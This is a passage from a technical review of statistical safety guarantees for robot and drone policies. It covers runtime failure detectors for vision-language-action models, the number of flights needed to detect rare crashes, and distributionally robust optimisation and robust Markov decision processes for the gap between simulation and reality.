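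A second experiment compared the method with two standard detectors, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit. A small drone picked a manoeuvre from a depth image, and the cost depended on how close it came to an obstacle, so a near miss raised the cost even without a crash. Each detector tested ten environments at a time. In one setting, four randomly placed obstacles made the scenes look different but left the policy's expected cost almost unchanged. Maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of these sets, MaxLogit flagged 98.6%, and the cost-based tests flagged 0.1%.

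The standard detectors flagged more of the sets in which the cost had risen slightly than the cost-based tests, which usually returned "unknown" for those sets.

On the real drone, the team used a fan to create wind of up to about 5 metres per second. The depth images did not show the wind, so no detector that relied on the policy's inputs or outputs could have detected it. The confidence of the cost-based tests rose with the wind, and they raised an alarm at full strength. With the fan off, they raised none, and the team concluded that the sim-to-real gap had not harmed the policy. Ten flights are weak evidence of this, because the tests also raised no alarm over ten flights through narrower gaps, a course designed to be harder.

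### The cost of waiting for evidence

The bowls were easy to detect because the failure rate jumped. A small rise in the rate of a rare failure takes far longer to detect. If the failure rate exceeds the certified limit by $g$, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about $\ln(20)/(2g^2)$ runs to reach the 5% level. A rise from 10% to 50% takes about 10 runs to detect. If a drone's crash rate rises from a certified 0.1% to 1%, detection takes about 18,500 flights, during which the drone would crash about 185 times.

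That number is so large mainly because the inequality has to allow for costs of any kind. When each flight either succeeds or fails, an exact binomial test needs a few hundred flights instead of 18,500. If the crash rate were still 0.1%, two or more crashes in 300 flights would happen only 3.7% of the time, so two crashes are enough for an alarm. A drone with a crash rate of 1% has an 80% chance of crashing at least twice in 300 flights. But the test cannot raise an alarm until the second crash.

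An operator would hardly wait until flight 300 to look at the results, but checking after every flight produces more false alarms unless the test corrects for it. *AnyRank* (2026) describes the same problem in comparisons of robot policies, where people may stop a trial whenever they like. In the drone example, an operator who applies the 5% level after each flight will raise an alarm if there is one crash in the first 51 flights or a second crash by flight 355. If the crash rate is still 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm by flight 355 is about 8.6%, and it keeps growing with further flights.

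Sequential tests solve this problem because they remain valid however often someone checks the results. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that they also needed far fewer robot trials than tests with a fixed number of runs. Giving partial credit reduced the number further in some comparisons. A drone operator could similarly score near misses to learn from flights that end safely.

Farid and colleagues designed their tests for a fixed batch of runs. As future work, they list a version for continuous use and one that would use predicted costs, so that the robot does not have to fail before the test can detect a problem.

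### Stopping when plausible policies disagree

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes SeqRejectron, an algorithm that can stop a policy before it fails. It is for policies that learn by imitating an expert, such as a human driver. The algorithm needs recordings of the states the expert met and the actions the expert took in the training environment, but only of the states in the target environment. The target recordings could be dashcam footage from a new city, which shows where people drove but not how they turned the wheel.

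Many policies may fit the training recordings equally well. SeqRejectron keeps all the policies in its class that reproduce every recorded action, then picks one to control the system and a few others as validators. At each step, the system continues only if all the validators would choose the same action. A car that learned on dry roads can therefore keep driving through a scene it has never seen if every policy that fits the data would steer the same way.

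The algorithm uses the target recordings to choose validators. It fails if the controlling policy departs from what the expert would do before any validator disagrees. Suppose $K$ validators and one more policy, standing in for the expert, are drawn at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the chance that the extra policy disagrees before all the validators is at most $1/(K+1)$, which is 5% for 19 validators. Goel and colleagues use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that a single way of choosing validators works about this well against every policy in the pool. The number of validators does not depend on the length of the run or the number of policies.

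This leads to two guarantees that hold together with high probability. In the training environment, the system rarely stops. In the target environment, its cost before it stops is at most slightly higher than the expert's cost over the same stretch. With $n$ recordings from each environment and a class of $|\Pi|$ policies, the bounds on the stopping rate and the excess cost both shrink roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. These guarantees assume that the expert's and learner's policies are deterministic. For policies that choose actions at random, the algorithm adds up the small differences between each validator and the controlling policy and stops when any validator's total passes a threshold. The guarantees are then weaker.

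Even for a class of a million policies, which is tiny compared with what a neural network can represent, the theorem requires about 78,000 recordings from the training environment to keep unnecessary stops there below 5%. This assumes 95% confidence and an algorithm tolerance of 0.1. With as many recordings from the target environment, the extra cost could still be up to 25% of the highest possible cost.

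The guarantees also assume that the expert's action in a given state is the same in both environments. This assumption fails if a drone must tilt further in wind but its state does not include the wind. Goel and colleagues extend the method to cases where no policy in the class matches the expert exactly, with guarantees that weaken as the mismatch grows.

Neither guarantee limits how often the system stops in the target environment. A drone that landed immediately on every real flight could satisfy both. To limit such stops, Goel and colleagues need a bound on the total variation distance between the two environments, which a simulator cannot supply.

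The main practical obstacle is the need for recordings of somebody doing the job well in the target environment, under conditions like those the system will meet. Such recordings are realistic to obtain for city driving but less so for a new kind of robot.

Goel and colleagues tested the idea in LunarLander, a simple simulated landing task. The learner had 30 recordings from a windless version and 30 recordings, without actions, from a version with sideways wind and a stronger initial push. With three validators and a suitable threshold, the system almost never handed over to the expert in windless conditions but often did in the wind, which brought the landing cost closer to the expert's. The theorems do not strictly cover this test because the team chose the validators with a faster approximate method. Both versions of the task were also simulated.

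### Predicting the failure of a single run

A failure predictor estimates, during a run, whether that run is about to go wrong. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained one for a drone that avoids obstacles. A neural network processed the last four depth images 20 times a second. Because the drone takes about half a second to stop, the network had to predict a crash at least ten images ahead.

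The team used 20,000 simulated environments and a PAC-Bayes bound on the predictor's errors. They deliberately made the task hard, so the drone crashed in 25% of ordinary environments and 51% of those with obstacles hidden behind others. The bound on the predictor's error rate, counting both misses and false alarms, was 12.8% for the ordinary environments and 15.4% for the others. In 15 real flights in each kind of environment, the predictor was wrong once in the ordinary ones and twice in the others. It predicted all 11 crashes, though at 95% confidence its true detection rate could be as low as 76%. In a similar experiment with a real robot arm, another predictor missed 2 of 23 failed grasps.

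These bounds cover both misses and false alarms, whereas conformal calibration on normal runs can bound only false alarms. But the bounds, like the certificate the alarm is meant to protect, hold only for environments drawn from the training distribution.

*SAFE* (2025) detects failures in vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. It found that when a run goes wrong, for example because the robot drops a pot, the model's internal features move into a similar region whatever the task. A small network trained on successful and failed runs turns these features into a failure score. Conformal calibration on successful runs then sets an alarm threshold that varies over the course of a run.

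SAFE's main advantage was on tasks absent from its training data. Across four simulated set-ups, its AUROC was 81% to 82% on familiar tasks and 77% to 78% on new ones. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis distance computed from the same kind of features fell from 80% to 67%. Reading the features adds less than a millisecond per step. Training SAFE requires failed runs, which are hard to collect on a real robot. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the need for them by detecting unusual features and successive plans that contradict each other.

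### SAFECAST

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFECAST* that SAFE's threshold is reliable only if the calibration runs resemble the runs in deployment. They try to prepare the detector for a change in conditions by creating small versions of that change beforehand. In simulation, they add objects that have nothing to do with the task, or have a language model rephrase the instruction in three ways. On the real robot, they also change backgrounds and objects. They rerun the unchanged robot policy under these conditions, record whether it succeeds, and add the results to the detector's training and calibration data. For training, they discard runs whose movements are nearly identical to those already collected.

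The test conditions included larger changes, such as new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, averaged over alarm thresholds from strict to lenient. OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST are vision-language-action (VLA) models.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
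|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST, extra training data only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST, extra calibration data only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST, both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but with π0 on the real robot, raising an alarm on every run would have scored higher than any of the detectors. This is partly because about 58% of those runs failed, which favours constant alarms, but the detectors also missed many failures. At the setting meant to limit false alarms to 10%, SAFECAST scored 0.30 with π0, the same as a detector that caught only 18% of failures and never raised a false alarm.

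Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a rise in AUROC on the real robot, from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These figures are hard to compare with those in other studies because the team measured the area only over the thresholds it tried. A detector that raises an alarm on every run scores 0 by this measure instead of the usual 0.5, so 0.38 doesn't mean the detector was worse than chance.

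A detector trained on simulated π0 runs, with real runs used only for calibration, scored 0.52 on the real robot, while one trained on the smaller set of real runs scored 0.48. The simulator's faults did less harm than the shortage of real data. The extra runs help only if the team guesses roughly which changes will occur, and pooling a wider range of changes generally made detection worse. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under an arbitrary shift.

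### Alarms before the failure

A detector can score well on these measures and still raise its alarm after the damage. In some of SAFE's real runs, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled when each failed run went wrong and counted an alarm only if it came by then. Their detector, VLA-TuG, learns from the part of a failed run before that moment.

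The team scored each detector on how many failures it caught in time while raising false alarms on at most 40% of successful runs. Flagging runs at random from the start would score 20 out of 100. On simulated tasks that needed a skill absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39, SAFE 30 and Mahalanobis distance 16. On new tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 26 and SAFE 25, so neither was much better than chance.

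VLA-TuG also sets its threshold differently. It selects one that, with 90% confidence, limits false alarms and guarantees a minimum share of timely alarms, and it returns no threshold if the data support none. In 14 simulated experiments, it returned no threshold 4 to 7 times, depending on the target. When it did return one, both guarantees held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for a standard conformal threshold. Fourteen experiments are too few for precise rates, but the guarantees clearly weakened when the tasks changed.

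*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect failures earlier by judging an action before the robot carries it out. One network scores the current camera image for signs of failure. Another predicts the features that the first network would extract from the scene after the proposed movements, and the system scores that prediction too. It raises an alarm if either score is too high. With OpenVLA, the first alarm in failed runs came on average 33% of the way through, compared with 64% for SAFE (a missed failure counts as 100%), and ReAP was also more accurate. With π0, ReAP was neither earlier nor more accurate than SAFE, so the benefit depends on the policy.

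Even a timely detector may be wrong most of the time when failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of alarms that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of runs fail, the detector catches at least a fraction $\beta$ of them, and it raises false alarms on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the others, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

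In their experiments, where failures were common, this guaranteed that at least 58% to 71% of alarms were right. If a drone instead crashed on 1% of flights, and a detector caught 90% of crashes and raised false alarms on 5% of safe flights, only about 15% of its alarms would be right.

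## The second view: allow in advance for a simulator that is wrong

An alarm helps only if there is still time to act on it. The drone that Farid and colleagues flew took about half a second to stop, so even a perfect detector could not save it from a gust that throws it into a wall in a third of a second. Some dangers, like the wind in the same team's experiments, also never show up in the sensor data.

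People who favour DRO want engineers to allow for the simulator's errors before deployment. If the deployment distribution lies within the chosen distance of the nominal one, a robust certificate holds in the real world without any alarm or fallback.

*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) as a middle way between two older approaches. Robust control protects against every disturbance within fixed bounds, however unlikely, and is often too cautious. Stochastic control assumes a known probability for each disturbance and can fail if those probabilities are wrong. DRO uses the simulator's probabilities but allows for errors in them.

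### The min-max problem

Let $Z$ stand for everything that varies from run to run, such as the wind and the position of obstacles, and let $\ell(\theta, Z)$ be the loss of a policy $\theta$ in such a run. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the lowest average loss under the nominal distribution $P$. DRO solves a different problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal P} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)], \qquad \mathcal P = \{Q : D(Q, P) \le r\}$$

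The ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution $Q$ whose distance $D$ from the nominal one is at most the radius $r$. The problem resembles a game in which the designer picks a policy, and an opponent who knows that policy then picks the distribution in the set that gives it the highest average loss. That loss is the worst-case risk. If the loss is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the worst-case risk is the highest failure probability under any distribution in the set.

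An engineer who already has a trained policy can skip the minimisation and calculate only the opponent's best choice, which gives a certificate for that policy. In this section, the opponent chooses once for a whole run. Handling an opponent that chooses again at every step requires methods from robust control and robust reinforcement learning.

The idea comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) write in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it is usually credited to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early work mostly used sets of distributions defined in this way, by fixing a few averages. In 2013, Ben-Tal and colleagues instead put the set around a reference distribution, with a radius that controls its size. Economists arrived at a similar rule by studying choice.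 Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, and in 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a theory in which people judge each option by its worst plausible probabilities. Engineers use the rule for the simpler reason that a limit on the worst case also applies to every other distribution in the set.

The distance determines which distributions the opponent can choose. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still gives Wasserstein distances, divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, and moment conditions as the standard examples.

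### Distances that reweight simulated runs

One family of distances, the f-divergences (also written φ-divergences), compares how likely each run is under the two distributions. Let $s(z) = Q(z)/P(z)$ be the number of times more likely a run $z$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. The divergence is the average of a penalty $\phi$ on this ratio:

$$D_\phi(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(s(Z))]$$

The penalty is zero when the ratio $s$ is 1. For the KL divergence, the penalty is $\phi(s) = s \ln s - s + 1$. An opponent with a KL budget can make some simulated runs more common and others rarer, but cannot add new ones. If no run in the nominal distribution fails, no distribution in the KL ball produces a failure, however large the radius. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes this point for events in general.

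Suppose a drone fails in 0.1% of simulated runs and the KL radius is 0.01. The opponent does best by making every failing run 8.16 times as likely and every successful run about 0.7% less likely. The penalty for a ratio of 8.16 is about 9.97, and failing runs make up 0.1% of the total, so these runs use almost the whole budget of 0.01. The worst-case failure rate is therefore about 0.8%. With a radius of 0.1, the opponent can make failures about 37 times as likely, and the worst case is about 3.7%.

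The radius also limits how much evidence each real run can give, on average, that the distribution has changed. Measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, this evidence is at most 0.01 per run at a radius of 0.01, even for someone who watches the runs in full. At that rate, it would take about 300 runs for the evidence to favour the changed distribution by 20 to 1. At a radius of 0.1, it would take about 30. A KL ball with a small radius therefore contains changes that an operator would not notice for a long time.

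An opponent can choose among infinitely many distributions, so nobody can check them one by one. A dual formula turns the search into a problem with a single unknown number $\lambda$:

$$\max_{Q:\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \| P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda > 0} \; \lambda r + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]$$

The formula follows from an inequality that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983, which Kuhn and colleagues derive in their survey. For any bounded function $f$,

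$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^f]$$

If we set $f = \ell/\lambda$, multiply by $\lambda$ and rearrange, we get an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$. Replacing the divergence with its largest allowed value $r$ then gives the right-hand side of the dual formula, which no longer contains $Q$ and so can be calculated from the nominal distribution alone. Every value of $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, and the smallest of these bounds is the exact worst case.

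In the example with a radius of 0.01, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.47. The first term is then 0.0047 and the second 0.0034, which add up to about 0.8%. An engineer who used $\lambda = 1$ would get 1.2%, which is looser but still correct.

The total variation distance uses the penalty $\frac{1}{2}|s - 1|$. Its opponent can replace a share $r$ of all runs with the worst runs possible, as the gust did. Some researchers restrict the opponent to runs the simulator can produce, so it replaces the best 2% of runs with copies of the worst simulated one.

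Extra simulation helps more under a KL radius than under a total variation radius. With 300,000 clean runs instead of 3,000, the certified simulated failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the worst case for a KL radius of 0.01 falls from 0.8% to about 0.23%. In the gust example, the same extra simulation barely changed the total. This is because the KL opponent can only raise the probability of failures that the simulator already produces.

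Two other members of the family are common. The χ² divergence uses the penalty $(s-1)^2$, and with it the average loss can rise by at most $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the loss in simulation. The squared Hellinger distance uses the penalty $\frac{1}{2}(\sqrt{s} - 1)^2$, and the Hellinger distance itself runs from 0 to 1.

A radius of 0.1 means something different for each distance, so the fairest way to compare them is to measure the same real change with each. In the earlier example, the share of flights involving crowded streets rose from 1% in simulation to 30% in a real city, and the crash rate rose from 0.07% to 0.64%. The table shows the size of this shift under each distance and the worst crash rate possible within a ball just large enough to contain it.

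| Distance | Size of this shift | Worst crash rate in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.29 | 29% |
| Hellinger | 0.34 | 23% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.78 | 17% |
| χ² | 8.5 | 7.8% |

All four limits are correct, but each is at least 12 times the real crash rate, because the real shift mostly added uneventful flights over crowded streets, while the opponent uses its whole budget to add crashes. The order in the table depends on the example. If the real world contains a gust that the simulator never produces, the KL and χ² divergences are infinite and give no useful limit, while total variation still does.

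### Distances that move simulated runs

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the runs themselves have to move. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other, when moving a grain costs its weight times the distance it travels. In symbols,

$$W_1(Q, P) = \min_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(Z, \hat Z) \sim \gamma}\,[d(Z, \hat Z)]$$

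where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing runs from $Q$ with runs from $P$, and $d$ is the distance between two runs. The opponent can now create runs that never occurred in simulation, but has to pay for how different they are.

Suppose a drone clears an obstacle by at least 0.5 metres in every simulated run, and the Wasserstein radius is 0.02 metres. The opponent has to move a run by at least 0.5 metres to cause a collision, but can move runs by at most 0.02 metres on average. The worst-case collision probability is therefore at most 0.02/0.5 = 4%. With a KL ball of any size, this probability would be zero, because no simulated run collides.

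The dual formula for the Wasserstein ball is

$$\max_{Q:\, W_1(Q, P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_{\hat z \sim P}\Big[\max_{z} \big(\ell(z) - \lambda\, d(z, \hat z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per metre of movement. For each simulated run $\hat z$, the inner maximum is the most damage any change can do after subtracting this penalty. In the example, a collision does damage of 1 and incurs a penalty of at least $0.5\lambda$. At $\lambda = 2$ per metre, that penalty is at least 1, so the second term is zero and the first is 2 × 0.02 = 4%.

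If 1% of the simulated runs had cleared the obstacle by only 0.1 metres, the opponent would start with those, because they need the least change to become failures. At the same penalty per metre, each would contribute 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which raises the worst case by 0.8 percentage points to 4.8%. Near misses in simulation thus count against a policy, even though they are not included in a plain count of failures.

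Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can change which policy an engineer chooses. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes and clears all obstacles by 0.25 metres, while another takes 12 minutes and clears them by 1 metre. A collision counts as 60 minutes of delay. In simulation, neither route has a collision, so the faster one is better. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.02 metres, the worst-case collision probabilities are 8% and 2%, which bring the expected totals to 14.8 and 13.2 minutes, so DRO would choose the slower route. With a radius below about 0.011 metres, it would choose the faster one.

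For some losses, the engineer can skip the optimisation. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each metre of movement, the worst-case average loss is at most the simulated average plus $L \times r$. Kuhn and colleagues note that this limit is exact for many linear prediction models.

Wasserstein distances come in different orders, and higher orders penalise long moves more heavily. The version above has order 1. Order 2 penalises the square of the distance, so with the same radius of 0.02 metres the opponent could make only 0.16% of the runs collide. Infinite order limits the movement of each run to 0.02 metres, so none could collide. An engineer who believes that reality differs from the simulator by a little in every run would choose a high order. Order 1 is safer against rare but large errors.

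The dual problems are easy when the inner maximum is easy to find. For clearances, this takes a single subtraction, but for a policy that reads camera images through a neural network, it means finding the most damaging change to each simulated run, which is hard. The lecture slides *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Shen and Zavlanos, 2025) replace the maximum with a smooth approximation so that standard training methods can handle it. With f-divergences, the problem is tractable for most penalties in use when there are finitely many possible outcomes, according to an earlier review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019).

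Shen and Zavlanos also compared KL and Wasserstein balls on records from a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients. They created a shift by removing from the training data half of the patients who were not fully conscious. The average cost, based on events such as death or a second stroke, was 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. A KL ball gave worst-case costs of 0.30 at a radius of 0.01 and 0.374 at 0.1, both below the test cost. At a radius of 1, it gave 0.74, nearly twice the test cost. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.03 gave 0.53, which was safe but about 40% too high. The trial involved no robots, but the shift was known and the outcomes were measured, and the results show how strongly the worst-case cost depends on the radius.

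Outliers in the nominal distribution can also leave the real distribution outside the ball. Suppose a glitch in the physics engine throws the drone 100 metres off course in 1% of simulated runs, and the simulator is otherwise perfect. The Wasserstein distance between simulation and reality is then 1 metre, so a ball with a radius of 0.02 metres would not contain the real distribution. Shen and Zavlanos describe a modified distance that lets the opponent discard some of the data, subject to a penalty, and combine it with a function that penalises outliers. Someone who knows what an outlier looks like has to supply that function.

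### Moment conditions

An engineer can also fix a few averages, or moments, and leave the rest of the distribution unspecified. Suppose the engineer knows only that a drone strays from its planned path by 0.05 metres on average, and that there is a wall 0.5 metres away. Markov's inequality limits the probability of straying at least 0.5 metres to 0.05/0.5 = 10%. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this inequality is itself the solution to a DRO problem. The opponent reaches 10% by choosing a distribution in which the drone stays on its path 90% of the time and strays by exactly 0.5 metres the rest of the time.

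Knowing the variance as well helps a lot. If the drone's sideways error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the 0.5 metres to the wall is 10 standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error that large in either direction is at most 1/10², or 1%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the probability would be about 1 in 10²³. The opponent can raise it to 1% without changing the mean or the variance, by placing 0.5% of the errors at the wall, 0.5% at the same distance on the other side and the rest at zero.

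This set always contains implausible distributions, and more data cannot shrink it to a single distribution, because very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. Its advantage is that engineers need only a few numbers, which they may be able to measure on the real system. To allow for errors in these numbers, Delage and Ye proposed in 2010 a set that lets the mean and variance vary around their estimates, and showed how large to make it so that it contains the true distribution with any chosen confidence. If the estimates come from simulated runs, though, this guarantee applies to the simulator's distribution, not the real system's.

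### Making an existing certificate robust

These formulas also apply to policies trained without DRO. Anyone with a certificate from simulation can calculate how much it weakens if reality lies within a given distance of the simulator. For example, the 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean flights becomes 0.8% for a KL radius of 0.01. The 95% confidence carries over because the worst case increases with the simulated failure rate.

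Vincent and colleagues do the same for other kinds of limit, using their one-sided distance between the simulated and real costs. If that distance is at most 0.02, an engineer who wants to state a delivery time that 90% of real flights will meet has to use the time that 92% of simulated flights meet. For the average cost, the method in effect replaces the lowest-cost 2% of runs with runs at the highest possible cost, as the total variation opponent would. The team tested robust limits on failure probability with a four-legged robot. The "real" robot was also simulated, but its starting position varied more than the original simulation assumed. The limits kept their promised confidence whenever the failure rate rose by no more than the tolerance.

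#### A certificate for black-box models

For large neural networks, earlier certificates against distribution shift were mostly out of reach. They usually relied on Wasserstein balls and required the network to be smooth, with a known limit on how quickly its output could change. Even computing that limit is NP-hard for a common type of network. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, which uses the Hellinger distance. Their certificate needs only the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the loss on the nominal distribution, and the highest possible loss $M$. For every distribution within a Hellinger distance $r$, as long as $r$ is not too large, the average loss is at most

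$$\mu + 2 C_r \sigma + r^2 (2 - r^2)\left[M - \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{M - \mu}\right], \qquad C_r = r (1 - r^2)\sqrt{2 - r^2}$$

The proof treats each distribution as an arrow of length 1, and the Hellinger distance fixes the largest angle between two arrows. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to a rotation. If the nominal failure rate is $p$, the worst case is

$$\sin^2\!\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \arccos(1 - r^2)\right)$$

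The first angle represents the simulated failure rate, and the second is the furthest the opponent can turn the arrow towards failure. In the gust example, the Hellinger distance is about 0.1, and the formula turns a simulated failure rate of 0.1% into a worst case of 3.0%. The true rate is 2.1%.

Weber and colleagues applied the certificate, at 99% confidence, to an image classifier with 1,000 classes and to language models. They then changed the mix of classes at random 100,000 times on two smaller datasets. The certificate held, but the certified error was clearly higher than the measured one, partly because random mixes seldom hit the worst case and partly because the ball contains every kind of shift of that size, not only changes in the mix.

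The certificate was much tighter in an experiment with coloured digits, where the classifier learned to rely on colour and the team then gradually swapped the colours. If a classifier is always right on the original images and always wrong on the swapped ones, swapping 10% of the images causes exactly 10% errors, which matches the formula. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore come close to the worst case in practice.

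In a synthetic test where every data point moved by the same amount, the Hellinger certificate stayed about equally tight as the networks grew, while two Wasserstein certificates became loose. If a camera instead added a little grain to every image, the Wasserstein distance would be small because each image moves only slightly. But almost none of the images could have come from the simulator, so the Hellinger distance may be close to 1, which would make the Hellinger certificate useless. Weber and colleagues also say that estimating the Hellinger distance from real data remains largely an open problem.

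#### Reachable sets with a safety margin

Pantazis and Chong (2026) apply the Wasserstein distance to the movement of a whole system in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*. A reachable set contains the states a system can be in at a given time. The formal proofs for aircraft described earlier use sets calculated from equations of motion. Pantazis and Chong instead estimate the sets from sample runs, without needing the equations.

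Their method takes $N$ recorded runs and fits a simple shape, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, around the states at each time step. A run may stick out of the shapes, but only at a penalty. A high penalty gives large shapes that contain nearly all runs, and a low one gives smaller shapes that ignore outliers. The method also tries to keep each run inside the shapes when the run is shifted by up to a margin $R$ in any direction. It then counts the runs that touch the boundary or stick out under at least one such shift. A formula uses this count and $N$ to give a limit $\bar\epsilon$ on the probability that a new run, shifted by up to $R$, would leave the shapes.

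This margin also protects against a change in the distribution. For every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $r$ of the original, with the same confidence,

$$\text{probability of leaving the sets} \;\le\; \bar\epsilon + \frac{r}{R}$$

The second term again comes from Markov's inequality. The average run moves by at most $r$, so at most a share $r/R$ of the runs can move further than $R$, and the margin covers the rest. The drone example is a special case with a margin of 0.5 metres and a radius of 0.02 metres, which makes the second term 4%. If the certificate for the shifted runs were 1%, the total would be 5%.

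Pantazis and Chong tested the guarantee on a simulated system with two state variables over 25 time steps. In each of five experiments, they fitted the shapes to 1,000 runs and tested them on 3,000 runs from a slightly different distribution. The starting states and disturbances in the test runs varied about 5% more and had different averages. The share of runs that left the sets was always below the limit for all three types of shape.

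They had created the change themselves, so they could also calculate that the changed distribution was within a Wasserstein distance of 0.0243. Even for this small shift, the margin would have to be almost 0.5 to keep the second term below 5%. A larger margin tightens the limit but also makes the sets larger. An engineer can use the guarantee to rule out a collision only if the sets do not overlap any obstacle, so in a narrow corridor, any margin large enough to give a useful limit may make the sets too large to fit.

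## Robust control and robust reinforcement learning for the move from simulator to reality

The opponent in the previous section chose one distribution for a whole run. A robot makes many decisions in a run, each starting from the state the last one left it in, so an error affects everything that follows. Robust control and robust reinforcement learning therefore let the opponent choose again at every step.

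### How small errors add up

Suppose that, for any state and command, the simulator's distribution of next states differs from the real one by at most 1% in total variation. A simulated run and a real run that start in the same state can then be paired so that they have at least a 99% chance of still agreeing after one step. After 100 steps, that chance is at least $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and it can be that low in the worst case. The total variation distance between whole runs can therefore reach about 63%, so a drone that almost never crashes in simulation could crash on about 63% of its real flights. The figure would be about 10% for 10 steps and over 99% for 500 steps.

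Reinforcement learning often works with endless runs and a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which makes each step count a little less than the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* uses a formula for how far the real expected cost can exceed the simulated one:

$$\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

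Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step, $\varepsilon_0$ is the total variation distance between the simulated and real starting states, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the average distance per step. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which acts as the length of the run, appears twice, so the limit grows with the square of the length. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and matching starting states, $\varepsilon_T = 0.01$ gives a limit of 99, when the highest possible total cost is 100, and $\varepsilon_T = 0.0001$ gives about 1.

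The average $\varepsilon_T$ covers only the situations that the policy visits in simulation. Two policies trained in the same simulator can therefore have very different gaps, and a policy that avoids situations the simulator gets wrong has a smaller gap.

These limits are often far too pessimistic. A real drone that drifts two centimetres from its simulated path no longer matches the simulation, but a good controller will bring it back. Some methods therefore use the Wasserstein distance, under which a small displacement is a small error.

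### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state $s$ and the policy chooses an action $a$. The action yields a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves the system to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

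A robust Markov decision process replaces the simulator's distribution for each state and action with an ambiguity set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, which contains every distribution within a chosen radius of it. (This literature calls it an uncertainty set and often calls the opponent "nature".) Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the equation that the best worst-case values satisfy, the robust Bellman equation:

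$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum is over the policy's next action, and the minimum is over the opponent's choice of where the system goes. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

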